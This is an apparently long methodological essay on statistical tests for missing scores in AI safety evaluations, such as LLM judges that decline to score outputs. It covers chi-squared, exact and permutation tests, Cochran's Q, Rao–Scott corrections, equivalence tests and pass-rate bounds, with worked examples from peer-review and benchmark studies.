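The table applies the test to the second experiment. It uses 998 as the sample size for industrial and information engineering, although the paper prints 890.

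| Field | Articles sampled | No peer grade | Rate | Expected if rates were equal | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1,524 | 231 | 15.2% | 100.0 | 183.7 |
| Industrial and information engineering | 998 | 108 | 10.8% | 65.5 | 29.6 |
| Biology | 1,037 | 86 | 8.3% | 68.0 | 5.1 |
| Mathematics and informatics | 467 | 23 | 4.9% | 30.6 | 2.0 |
| Psychology | 180 | 5 | 2.8% | 11.8 | 4.2 |
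| Economics and statistics | 512 | 14 | 2.7% | 33.6 | 12.2 |
| Earth sciences | 394 | 6 | 1.5% | 25.8 | 16.3 |
| Chemistry | 662 | 9 | 1.4% | 43.4 | 29.2 |
| Civil engineering | 237 | 3 | 1.3% | 15.5 | 10.8 |
| Agricultural and veterinary sciences | 638 | 8 | 1.3% | 41.9 | 29.3 |
| Physics | 1,018 | 10 | 1.0% | 66.8 | 51.7 |
| All fields | 7,667 | 503 | 6.6% | 503 | 374.2 |

With 11 fields there are 10 degrees of freedom, so R would average about 10 if the rates were equal, but it is 374. Baccini and colleagues report a P-value below 10^−16 and reject equal rates, which contradicts the agency's claim.

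Ordinary Monte Carlo simulation can't have produced that P-value, because it would need about 10^16 arrangements, which would take more than 300 years at a million per second. The chi-squared approximation gives a P-value of about 10^−74. The exponent is unreliable so far out in the tail, but the approximation is otherwise reasonable here, since even psychology, the smallest field, has an expected count of about 12. The exact test matters much more for a small safety evaluation than it did for the data that inspired it.

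Medicine accounts for about half of R, but other fields differ too, since R is still 210 on 9 degrees of freedom without it. The five fields with rates between 1.0% and 1.5% are consistent with a single rate, with an R of 0.9 on 4 degrees of freedom when tested alone. Picking out similar fields after seeing the data makes R small, so this isn't a proper test, but it suggests that reviewers in those fields refused at about the same low rate. Baccini and colleagues note that nobody knows why the reviewers refused.

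### Apparent errors in the paper

The sample of 890 for industrial and information engineering is probably a mistake. With that figure, the column adds up to 7,559, but the paper gives the total as 7,667. The difference of 108 equals the number of articles in that field without a peer grade, so someone may have entered the number of graded articles instead of the number sampled. Adding the 108 gives 998, which also fits the sampling rate better. It is 10.1% of the field's 9,930 articles, in line with the 9.3% to 10.1% in the other fields, whereas 890 is 9.0%. Using 890 raises R to 385 but doesn't change the conclusion.

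The Bayes factor that Baccini and colleagues report appears to be inverted. They define B10 with unequal rates in the numerator, so strong evidence against equal rates should make it very large. They report a value below 10^−16 and conclude that equal rates are unlikely, but under their definition a value that small would be overwhelming evidence for equal rates. Their formula gives about 2 × 10^68 for these counts, so they probably reported the inverse, about 5 × 10^−69. Their conclusion is right, but a reader who took a small B10 to mean unequal rates would get every result backwards.

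Both slips appear in the preprint and in the version that Baccini and colleagues published in the journal PLOS ONE. The published version adds "missing rates" of 21.6% for medicine and 14.6% for industrial and information engineering. These rates are the number of missing articles divided by the number that had both a formula grade and a peer grade (1,071 in medicine and 739 in engineering). Dividing by the number sampled gives 15.2% and 10.8%, the rates that the test uses. Safety testers could make the same mistake by dividing unscored outputs by scored ones. If 100 of 1,000 outputs were unscored, they would get a rate of 11.1% instead of 10%.

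## Testing across models and harm categories

The Italian study grouped its missing grades only by field. Safety testers usually need two groupings, because they give the same prompts to several target models and sort those prompts into harm categories. They can count the unscored outputs in a table with a row for each model and a column for each category.

Suppose four models each answer 50 weapons prompts and 50 fraud prompts. The judge refuses to score any model's reply to five of the weapons prompts and one of the fraud prompts. Menezes and colleagues found a similar pattern with two Manacá prompts.

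| | Weapons | Fraud | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 6 of 100 |
| Model 2 | 5 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 6 of 100 |
| Model 3 | 5 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 6 of 100 |
| Model 4 | 5 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 6 of 100 |
| All models | 20 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 24 of 400 |

Testers can use this table to check three hypotheses. The first is that all four models, whose totals are on the right, have the same underlying rate of missing scores. The second is that weapons and fraud, whose totals are at the bottom, have the same underlying rate. The third is that there is no interaction, meaning that the difference between weapons and fraud is the same for every model.

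Whether two differences are equal depends on the scale. Statisticians usually compare odds, the chance of a missing score divided by the chance of a recorded one. If the judge skips 2% of one model's fraud outputs and 10% of its weapons outputs, the odds are about 5.4 times as high for weapons. The same ratio would take another model from 4% to 18.5%. The two models then show no interaction in the odds, but the difference is 8 percentage points for one and 14.5 for the other. Composition bias depends on percentage points, so testers should check those too.

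### Which hypothesis matters for which claim

For one model's pooled pass rate, the hypothesis to test is that the model's scores are missing at the same rate in every harm category. If the model gave one reply per prompt, testers can apply the basic exact test to its row unchanged.

For a ranking, the interaction between model and harm category matters most. In the earlier example, the judge skipped half of one model's weapons outputs and half of its rival's fraud outputs. Both models and both categories lost the same number of scores, so R is zero across models and across categories. The missing scores still reversed the ranking, and only a test for interaction could have detected the imbalance.

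Two models can lose different shares of their scores without either having composition bias, as when one loses 10% in every category and the other loses 2% in each. The difference is still worth explaining, because the model that loses more has more room for bias within each category. When missing-score rates differ across categories but follow the same pattern for every model, they mainly distort pooled pass rates, though they can also change the ranking of models with different strengths.

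### Twenty-four outputs or six prompts

If we treat all 400 outputs as independent, the weapons rate is 10%, the fraud rate is 2% and the overall rate is 6%. Then

R = 200 × (0.04² + 0.04²) / (0.06 × 0.94) = 11.3

With one degree of freedom, P is about 0.0008, which looks like strong evidence that the judge skips more weapons outputs.

But the judge refused only six prompts, and each produced four missing scores because four models had answered it. With ten models, R would have been 28 without any new evidence about weapons. Counting each prompt once, the judge refused 5 of 50 weapons prompts and 1 of 50 fraud prompts, and R is 2.8. There are about 1.19 billion ways to choose six prompts from 100, and about 244 million of them put at least five in one category. The exact P-value is therefore 0.20, which is weak evidence of a difference.

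Testing each model separately doesn't help either. It gives 0.20 four times, but these are four copies of one result.

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* about a study in which four models answered the same prompts in six languages. Responses to the same original prompt are correlated, so treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

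A common measure of the problem is the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. Dividing the number of outputs by D gives the effective sample size. In the example, m is 4 and ρ is 1, so D is 4 and the 400 outputs are worth 100.

Real correlations are usually weaker, but they can still matter. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) gave 120 prompts to four models five times each and recorded whether each reply named an individual professional, such as an estate agent. The correlation between replies to the same prompt was 0.258. With 20 replies per prompt, this gives a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 replies provided only as much information as 407 independent ones.

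When a test samples several replies per prompt, it is also important to say whether counts refer to prompts or replies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a test of Claude 2 in which Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful reply. Readers can't calculate the share of harmful replies from that count. Similarly, with five replies per prompt, "four prompts had missing scores" could mean anything from four to 20 missing scores.

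### Comparing models on the same prompts

Shared prompts have the opposite effect on a comparison between models. Every model gets the same prompts, so the difficult ones raise all the unscored rates together. The ordinary test wrongly treats this shared variation as noise, which makes it too likely to miss real differences between models.

Suppose the judge also refuses to score five more of model 4's replies, on prompts where it scored the other three models. Model 4 now has 11 unscored outputs and the others have six each. The ordinary test gives P = 0.43. But on every prompt where the judge scored some models and not others, only model 4's score is missing, which would be very unlikely if the judge treated all four models alike.

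Cochran's Q is a test for this situation. For K models, let c_j be the number of unscored outputs for model j, s_i the number of models with a missing score on prompt i, and y the total. Then

Q = (K − 1)(K Σ c_j² − y²) / (K y − Σ s_i²)

If the judge treats all the models alike, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. A prompt adds nothing to the denominator if all its scores are present or all are missing, so the test relies on the mixed prompts. Here

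Q = 3 × (4 × 229 − 29²) / (4 × 29 − 101) = 225 / 15 = 15

and P is about 0.002.

With only five mixed prompts, an exact version is safer. Testers keep the number of missing scores on each prompt fixed and list every way to assign them to models. Each of the five extra missing scores could belong to any of four models, which gives 1,024 arrangements. Four of these put all five on the same model, so P is 4/1,024, or 0.004. In larger evaluations, testers can draw random arrangements instead and use the same (k + 1)/(B + 1) formula.

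In the original table, where the judge refused the same six prompts for every model, there are no mixed prompts and Q is 0/0. According to its documentation, the statistical software library IMSL returns an undefined Q and a P-value of 1 when the data are all ones or all zeros. A P-value of 1 is also sensible here, since the refusals give no sign that the judge treats the models differently.

With two models, Cochran's Q becomes McNemar's test, which compares the number of prompts where only the first model lacks a score with the number where only the second does. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses Cochran's Q to compare the whole group of models' answers to the same questions, and McNemar's test to compare pairs. Testers can use the same code for missing scores by replacing "correct" with "unscored".

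### Comparing categories by shuffling whole prompts

To test categories, testers should count how many models lack a score on each prompt, then repeatedly shuffle the category labels among the prompts and recalculate R each time. A prompt with four missing scores keeps all four in every shuffle, so the test doesn't treat a single refusal as four independent pieces of evidence. In the example, this again gives the exact P-value of 0.20. The method also works when the judge refuses a prompt for only some of the models.

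*Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) gives the general rule for brain-imaging studies, where each person may be scanned several times. A shuffle is valid only if it wouldn't change the joint distribution of the data when the null hypothesis is true. Depending on the design, this may allow shuffling within blocks of related observations or shuffling entire blocks. In a safety evaluation, each prompt is a block, so testers shuffle within prompts to compare models and shuffle whole prompts to compare harm categories.

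The block may need to contain more than one prompt. If a team writes ten rewordings of one request about nerve agents, a judge that refuses to score one will probably refuse the others, so all ten should be in the same block.

*Multi-level block permutation* reports that shuffling in blocks controls false alarms even when observations depend strongly on each other, but loses some power to detect real differences. With six refused prompts across two equal categories, the P-value would fall below 0.05 only if all six were in the same category, and it would then be 0.027.

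### The Rao–Scott correction

Survey statisticians more often use the Rao–Scott correction, which adjusts the chi-squared statistic for clustering. In its simplest form it is

R_RS = R / D

With more than two categories, different cells of the table can have different design effects. SAS's *Rao-Scott Chi-Square Test*, the manual page for a widely used statistics program, gives the general formula for a table with r rows and c columns:

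D = [Σ (1 − p_cell) d_cell − Σ (1 − p_row) d_row − Σ (1 − p_col) d_col] / [(r − 1)(c − 1)]

Here p is the proportion of outputs in a cell, row or column, and d is the design effect for that proportion. The rows are harm categories, and the two columns are "scored" and "unscored". In the example, every d is about 4, so D is also about 4. The corrected R is 2.8 and P is about 0.09.

That is still less than half the exact value of 0.20. The correction accounts for the clustering but relies on a large-sample approximation, and each category has only three expected refusals. SAS also describes a second-order version, which adjusts for how much the design effects vary.

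Hu, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Applying chi-square tests to examine homogeneity of proportions*, tested the correction on an artificial population of 100,000. When there was no real difference, the first-order version gave a false alarm in 2% to 6% of simulations, close to the intended 5%. Clustering reduced its power. In one comparison, it detected a real difference 76% of the time with two simple random samples, but only 57% with two clustered ones. However, the rarest answer in these simulations had a probability of about 15%, so we can learn little from them about how the test performs when a judge skips 2% of outputs.

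Survey researchers apply the correction to missing responses. The R package documented in *chisq_test_ind_response function* tests whether responding to a survey is independent of characteristics such as race or sex. Safety testers could use it with harm category as the characteristic and the prompt as the cluster. The function leaves out ineligible people, and testers should likewise leave out outputs that nobody planned to score.

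According to tidy-survey-r's *Statistical testing*, the ordinary chi-squared function accepts a table of counts, but the survey version needs individual records, in this case one per output, to calculate the variance correctly. If a team publishes only the model-by-category table, readers can't make the correction, because the table doesn't show whether the same prompts went unscored for every model.

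Testers shouldn't use this correction to compare models, because the ordinary test is already too cautious there and dividing R by 4 would make it even more cautious.

### Testing for interaction

Logistic regression can include models, categories and their interaction together. For model m, category c and prompt i, the equation is

log[θ / (1 − θ)] = μ + α_m + β_c + γ_mc + v_i

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the score is missing. The term α_m captures differences between models, β_c differences between categories, and v_i whatever makes a particular prompt hard to score. If models and categories do not interact, every γ_mc is zero. Testers fit the equation with and without the γ terms and check whether adding them improves the fit by more than chance would. With K models and L categories, the test has (K − 1)(L − 1) degrees of freedom.

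Garg and colleagues use a variant called generalized estimating equations (GEE), which has no v_i term and instead adjusts the standard errors for correlation among responses to the same prompt. This adjustment needs a reasonable number of clusters (here, prompts). *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites a common minimum of about 50 and warns that with 11 to 20, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate may have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also found that intervals based on clustered standard errors were unreliable in small evaluations. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage across sample sizes, among the methods it compared.

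For two models, there is an exact test that doesn't need a regression. Testers keep only the prompts where exactly one model lacks a score, then check whether the split between the models differs by category. Suppose the counts are:

| | Only model A unscored | Only model B unscored |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 9 | 1 |
| Fraud | 2 | 8 |

The judge tends to skip model A's weapons replies and model B's fraud replies, the pattern that can reverse a ranking. Fisher's exact test, the basic exact test applied to two groups, gives P = 0.005 for the difference between the rows. Combining the two categories hides this pattern, because the overall split is 11 to 9 and McNemar's test gives P = 0.82.

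### Small cells and many tests

A full table of unscored outputs by model and policy area can have many nearly empty cells. Four models and 16 policy areas (the number Anthropic uses) make 64 cells. With 50 prompts per area and an unscored rate of 2%, each cell would have one unscored output on average, and more than a third would have none.

When a cell has no missing scores, logistic regression's best estimate of the log odds of a missing score there is minus infinity. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* uses a regression with a prior that makes very large model effects unlikely, and a similar prior on the other terms would keep these estimates finite. Testers can also merge related categories, as long as they choose the groups before seeing the counts. The permutation tests remain valid in a sparse table, but they may have almost no power.

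Testing many categories also produces false alarms. If a team tests 16 categories separately at the 5% level and the tests are independent, it has a 56% chance of at least one false alarm. Holm's method limits this chance to 5%. It compares the smallest P-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first P-value above its threshold. Garg and colleagues applied it to sets of 24 tests.

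The correction for multiple testing should cover every test the team ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies Holm's method to all pairs of models, including any the user might prefer not to report. It also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it flags.

Strict corrections for multiple testing may be the wrong priority when looking for patterns in missing scores. A false alarm takes someone an hour of reading unscored outputs, but a missed pattern can leave a misleading pass rate in a published report. A reasonable compromise is to run one overall test for each of the three hypotheses and use the uncorrected results for individual categories only to decide which outputs to read first.

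### SomaliBench: uneven counts, small consequences

If the outputs in Dahir's test are independent, the judge's 12 refusals in English and 22 in Somali give an R of about 3.1 and the exact P-value of 0.11 calculated earlier, so the test doesn't clearly reject equal rates.

The outputs aren't independent, though, since each prompt appears eight times, in two languages for four models. A better test would randomly swap the language labels within each translated pair of prompts, making the same swap for all four models. The result would depend on which prompts the refusals fell on, but Dahir reports refusals by language and not by prompt. P would be 0.002 if the 12 English refusals were matched one for one by Somali refusals on the same prompts, and the ten extra Somali refusals fell on ten other prompts. P would be about 0.5 if the judge refused all four models' outputs on three prompts in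 English, and in Somali refused all four on five different prompts and two on a sixth.

Whatever the right P-value is, the missing scores had little effect on the refusal rates. Dahir's published results include the hand labels for the 34 declined outputs, so we can calculate what would have happened without them:

| | English | Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals among all outputs | 379 of 400 (94.75%) | 97 of 400 (24.25%) |
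| Refusals among outputs the judge scored | 367 of 388 (94.59%) | 95 of 378 (25.13%) |
| Effect of dropping the rest | −0.16 points | +0.88 points |

The difference between the languages would have been 69.5 points instead of 70.5. Pooled across languages, the refusal rate would have risen from 59.5% to 60.3%. About 0.45 points of that rise comes from composition bias, because the judge skipped more outputs in the language where the models refused less. The other 0.36 points come from within-stratum bias.

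The outputs the judge declined to score were all hand-labeled as refusals in English, but mostly as "unclear" in Somali. This difference comes mostly from the target models, which refused nearly everything in English and often wrote nonsense in Somali. Among the Somali outputs, 68% of those the judge scored were unclear, compared with 77% of those it declined. Dropping the declined outputs therefore removed a fairly typical sample, except that it contained fewer Somali refusals than expected, which could be chance.

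The effect was also small because few scores were missing. Only 22 of the Somali outputs (5.5%) were unscored, so even if all of them had been refusals, dropping them would have moved the Somali rate by about four points.

### AMEL: a tiny P-value from repeated questions

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) studied whether a judge's earlier verdicts influence its later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after a series of earlier verdicts. Of 84,088 responses, 5,965 (7.09%) contained no verdict the software could read.

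The unreadable share was 9.71% with no conversation history, 6.29% after mostly "no" verdicts, 7.38% after mostly "yes" verdicts and 6.96% after an even mix. Temkit reports a chi-squared statistic of 96.58 on three degrees of freedom (P < 10^−20). This test compares the four kinds of history, not models or subject areas.

The differences between models were far larger. The unreadable share was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B, 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Qwen and Opus together produced 68% of the unreadable responses, often because they answered "it depends". The same formula applied across models would give a statistic above 10,000.

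Temkit's limitations section attributes most of the variation between histories to Opus. But the appendix reports that Opus's rate didn't vary significantly with history. If so, Opus can't have caused the variation. A table of unreadable responses by model and history would show which models caused it.

Temkit's statistic also treats all 84,088 responses as independent, which they weren't. Each model answered each question ten times under the same conditions, and a model that hedges once will often hedge again. If the ten repeats always agreed, the design effect would be 10, the statistic would fall to 9.7 and P would rise to about 0.02. A design effect just above 12 would push P past 0.05, which is possible because each question also appeared with four different lengths of history.

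However, every question appeared under all four kinds of history, which makes the ordinary test too cautious, as happens when models share prompts. The published totals don't show which effect is stronger. A permutation test could settle this by keeping each set of ten repeats together and shuffling the history labels within each question. Temkit has released the responses, so anyone could run this test.

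Temkit also checked how much the unreadable responses could affect the main result. Earlier verdicts changed later ones by an average of about five percentage points, or −0.17 in standardised units, where a negative value means a shift towards "no" overall. Temkit filled in every unreadable response with whichever verdict would most reduce the effect, then with whichever would most increase it. The effect ranged from −0.025 to −0.32. (The appendix seems to swap the descriptions of the two procedures, but this doesn't change the range.)

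Temkit concludes that the direction of the effect holds up because both ends of the range are negative, and it considers both extremes implausible. But the evidence at the lower end is very weak. The t-statistic there is −2.33, which gives a P-value of about 0.02, or 0.44 after the study's own correction for 22 tests. Elsewhere, Temkit estimates that the 8,387 measurements behind the main result carry only as much information as about 870 independent ones. With 870, the t-statistic would be about −0.7, so in the worst case, the 7% of responses without a verdict could account for nearly all of the measured effect.

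## What the test result does and does not show

A developer whose judge left some outputs unscored could run the exact test, get a P-value above 0.05 and argue as follows:

1. The test did not reject equal unscored rates.
2. So the unscored rates are equal across harm categories.
3. So the outputs went missing at random.
4. So the scored-only rate is unbiased.
5. So readers can trust the published pass rate.

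Each line sounds like a small step from the one before, but most of the steps fail.

### No evidence of a difference

Suppose a judge's underlying unscored rate is 2% for fraud and 6% for weapons, with 100 prompts in each category. At the 5% level, the exact test would reject equal rates only 17% of the time. If no fraud outputs are unscored, at least six weapons outputs must be unscored for P to fall below 0.05. If two fraud outputs are unscored, the threshold rises to ten. Detecting this threefold difference 80% of the time would take more than 400 prompts per category.

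A test this weak will probably not reject the hypothesis that the rates are equal, even if they differ. Relying on it also gives developers a reason to run small evaluations, since using fewer prompts makes a rejection less likely.

No sample can prove that two rates are exactly equal, so requiring such proof would mean nobody could ever drop a missing score. Testers can instead show that the difference is too small to matter. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the rates differ by at least some margin, and testers need enough evidence to reject it. They usually run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

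*Inside the Unfair Judge* reports both a test for a difference and a test for equivalence. Human raters compared original answers with versions that a model had made wordier or terser, using a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. The average rating for overall quality was 2.94, which was not significantly different from 3 (P = 0.086). Because failing to find a difference is not evidence of equivalence, as the paper notes, it also reports an equivalence test with a margin of 0.30. The 90% interval, about 2.88 to 3.00, was inside the allowed range of 2.70 to 3.30.

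### How large a difference matters

For missing scores, testers can derive the margin from the composition bias they are willing to accept. That bias is the covariance between the categories' unscored rates θ and scored pass rates q, divided by the share of outputs scored. A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, and a standard deviation can't be larger than half the range. Therefore

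|composition bias| ≤ (range of θ × range of q) / [4(1 − θ̄)]

Suppose the pass rates run from 60% to 95%, the overall unscored rate is 4%, and the testers will accept half a percentage point of composition bias. The unscored rates can then differ by up to 5.5 percentage points (4 × 0.005 × 0.96 / 0.35).

If the judge leaves 2 of 100 fraud outputs and 6 of 100 weapons outputs unscored, the exact P-value is 0.28, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 8.5 points. The interval includes zero, so the ordinary test doesn't reject equal rates. It also extends past 5.5 points, so the equivalence test doesn't establish that the difference is negligible. The ordinary test alone would not show that the data are inconclusive.

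If both rates were really 4%, about 220 prompts per category would give an 80% chance of establishing equivalence. Testers who don't want to assume a range of pass rates can use the largest possible range, 100 points. The margin then shrinks to 1.9 points, and they need about 1,800 prompts per category. With more than two categories, every pair has to pass the equivalence test. Testers should set the margin before they see the counts, perhaps using pass rates from an earlier evaluation.

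By the same formula, rates of 2% and 6% would bias the pass rate by at most 0.36 points in this example. The test's low power is therefore a bigger problem for studying the judge than for ruling out composition bias. Testers can also calculate the composition bias in their own sample, because it depends only on recorded numbers.

A very large sample can lead to the opposite error. With 100,000 outputs in each of two categories and unscored rates of 2.0% and 2.2%, P is about 0.002, so the test rejects equal rates. But with the same range of pass rates, the composition bias is at most 0.02 points, so it would be a mistake to throw out the results because of this rejection.

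### From equal rates to random gaps

Even if the unscored rates are exactly equal, the judge may still be skipping the failures within each category, as in example B.

If a judge tends to skip dangerous replies, it should skip more outputs in categories where the target model gives more dangerous replies. Equal skip rates across categories are therefore some evidence that the judge isn't doing this. The strength of that evidence depends on the failure rates and the sample size.

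Suppose a target model fails on 10% of weapons prompts and 2% of fraud prompts, and the judge skips 40% of the unsafe replies and none of the safe ones. The unscored rates are then 4% and 0.8%. With 100 prompts in each category, the exact test would reject equal rates only about 11% of the time. The true pass rate is 94%, but the scored-only rate is about 96.3%. Nearly all of this 2.3-point error is within-stratum bias, with only 0.04 points from composition bias. If the model failed equally often in both categories, the unscored rates would be equal, and the test could not detect the judge's bias at any sample size.

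Unequal rates of missing scores don't rule out scores being missing at random, in Rubin's sense, either. In example A, scores were missing at random even though only weapons outputs lost them. Equal rates are needed only for scores to be missing *completely* at random, so a developer who drops the word "completely" may be making a claim the test didn't check.

A judge might also skip the same share of outputs in every harm category but mostly skip long replies, which a test by category would miss.

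Line 4 follows from line 3 if line 2 is also true, because both terms of the error are then zero on average. But the test has not established either line 2 or line 3.

### Letting the test choose the estimate

Some teams might report the scored-only rate if the test doesn't reject the hypothesis that missing scores are spread evenly, and correct for the mix of categories if it does. Economists have studied a similar plan in difference-in-differences research, which estimates a policy's effect by comparing changes in places with and without it. The method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy, so researchers often test whether their trends differed before it began.

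*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of this work, warns that these preliminary tests often have low power. It cites simulations by Roth, based on papers in three leading economics journals, in which differences that a test would catch only half the time often produced biases as large as the estimated effect. Selecting studies that pass can add more bias. According to *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018), the estimate stays unbiased after a pass if the trends are parallel, but the bias can get worse if they aren't.

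In one simulation in *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a policy with no effect appeared to have an effect 71.7% of the time because the trends weren't parallel. Among the simulated studies that passed the preliminary test, the false alarm rate was lower, at 24.9%, but still about five times the intended 5%.

The problem is milder for missing scores. An evaluation passes the test when its observed unscored rates are close together, and in that case the mix of categories is less distorted. With underlying unscored rates of 2% and 6%, the observed difference averages about 3.2 points among evaluations that pass the test, compared with 4 points overall. If the categories' pass rates are 95% and 60%, the average composition bias is about 0.29 points among evaluations that pass the test, compared with 0.36 overall. That is only about a fifth less bias, while correcting for the mix of categories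 every time would remove all of it. A team can avoid the problem by choosing its estimate before it runs the test.

Equivalence tests don't fully solve the pretest problem. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) applied them to data from a 2004 study and found that the reported effects might come from trend differences that ordinary preliminary tests couldn't detect. But *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* cautions that passing an equivalence test doesn't guarantee a valid confidence interval for the main result.

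*Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) offers intervals that remain valid after a pass. They rely on the assumption that if the measured violations before the policy are small enough, the unmeasured ones afterwards are no worse. In safety testing, the equivalent assumption would be that if unscored rates are similar across categories, unscored outputs resemble scored ones within each category. That would be hard to defend, as the example of the judge that skips 40% of unsafe replies shows.

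### Two published arguments for dropping gaps

*Inside the Unfair Judge* measured how irrelevant cues, such as a note that other reviewers disliked an answer, change a judge's mark out of 10. It excluded marks that the software couldn't read. It argued that this shouldn't bias the results because each of its seven judges had a failure rate below 3%, and the share of each failure type differed by no more than one percentage point between original and altered answers.

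The similar mix of failure types is weak evidence because it doesn't show how often failures happened. Failures could be three times as common for altered answers as for originals and still split the same way between, for example, verbal grades and marks outside the range. The paper reports failure rates by judge but not separately for original and altered answers. Each question had one original answer and 14 altered ones, so if the published rates pool them all, the originals have little effect on those rates. The paper also reports no equivalence test for the failures, although it reports one for the human ratings.

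The low failure rate is a better reason to trust the main finding. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, at 2.6%, and negative cues lowered its average mark by 0.85. Even if 2.6% of marks were missing for both kinds of answer, and every missing mark was a 10 for altered answers and a 1 for originals, the drop would still be about 0.60. The main finding therefore holds, but some of the much smaller effects of positive cues might not.

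Kearns (2025) analysed a public leaderboard of 4,576 models in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Results were incomplete for 181 models (4%). Kearns found no relationship between the missing results and model size, publication date or overall performance, and dropped the 181 models.

The passage reports no test, power or margin, so readers can't tell how large a relationship Kearns could have missed. But Kearns had a measure of how the incomplete models performed, which a test of unscored rates lacks. Comparing 181 models with 4,395 should detect a difference in average performance of about 0.2 standard deviations 80% of the time. A difference that size would shift the average for the whole leaderboard by less than 0.01 standard deviations, so dropping the incomplete models was probably harmless for averages. However, the thesis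 mainly analyses relationships between scores, which this calculation doesn't cover.

### Complete scoring, wrong scores

The last step of the developer's argument would fail even if the judge scored every output. Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 replies to one type of attack. Every judge scored every reply, so the unscored rates were all equal at zero. Yet the attack success rates based on the judges' verdicts ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while the rates based on human labels were 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

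Two of the judges also ranked the models in opposite orders. HarmBench's classifier put the attack success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, because it missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, including 14 involving misinformation. OpenAI's moderation tool put the rate at 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. It wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's replies, and 32 of those appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. One person assigned the human labels, so they aren't a perfect standard, but flagging a refusal as a successful attack is clearly an error.

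A developer might reply that every evaluation has some scoring errors and that validated judges make few. Some checks support this. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with the consensus of two human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies. In all five errors, the judge called a safe reply unsafe, so it understated the pass rate.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that a judge agreed with experts on 234 of 270 responses (86.7%). It also reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, which it describes as missing one violation in ten, but that rate is the 26 missed violations divided by all 270 responses. The paper's other figures imply that the experts found about 195 violations, so the judge missed roughly 13% of them. The judge also wrongly flagged 10 responses as violations, and the net effect of both kinds of error was a pass rate about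 six points too high.

A judge validated on one set of replies may be less accurate on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited four safety judges using 6,642 human labels on replies from four target models under five attack methods. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, many judges' accuracy was close to random guessing. On replies to undisguised harmful requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Accuracy also varied by harm category. Adding more judges didn't reliably help, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

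These results make judges look worse than they would in an ordinary evaluation. Human reviewers labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which leaves out the easy refusals. By the published counts, 5,205 of the flagged replies were harmless and 1,437 harmful, although the paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups. The audit is good evidence that judges raise false alarms on difficult replies, but little evidence of how much harm they miss. The researchers also left out proprietary models, partly because submitting harmful queries for judgment often got accounts suspended and could interrupt runs. This is another way for scores to go missing selectively.

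In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) compared garak's built-in judges with a language model judge on the same replies. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in six of those. The paper reports that attack success rates can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the judge. According to the appendix, this figure is the share of replies on which the language model judge disagreed with a second model that checked its verdicts. The success rate would change by that much only if every disagreement went in the same direction, so 33% is an upper limit on the possible error, not an observed change.

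### When a rejection is useful

Rejecting equal rates is more informative than failing to reject them. If testers have grouped related outputs correctly, a rejection is strong evidence that the judge doesn't have the same chance of failing on every output. With 1,000 prompts per category, the judge that skips 40% of unsafe replies would leave about 8 fraud outputs and 40 weapons outputs unscored, and P would be below 0.0001. The test wouldn't show whether the requests or the replies caused the failures, but the testers would know to read the 40 weapons outputs first.

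Rejecting equal rates of missing scores also makes it harder to justify pooling the scored outputs without adjustment. After Baccini and colleagues rejected equal rates, the Italian agency could no longer defend its pooled agreement figure by saying that the missing grades were evenly spread. A safety developer in this position can report each harm category separately or correct for the mix of categories. If it publishes the unadjusted rate, it should also publish the composition bias so that readers can see whether the uneven gaps made a practical difference. SomaliBench's published counts allow readers to calculate this bias themselves.

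## Estimating a pass rate when scores are missing

Each of the 100 unscored outputs would have either passed or failed, so the pass rate is between 85.5% (if all of them had failed) and 95.5% (if all had passed). A developer can narrow this range only by scoring more of the outputs or by making an assumption about the missing scores.

### Worst-case bounds

These two figures are worst-case bounds, the pass rates if every unscored output had failed or every one had passed. If q is the pass rate of the scored outputs and θ is the unscored rate, the true pass rate P satisfies

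q(1 − θ) ≤ P ≤ q(1 − θ) + θ

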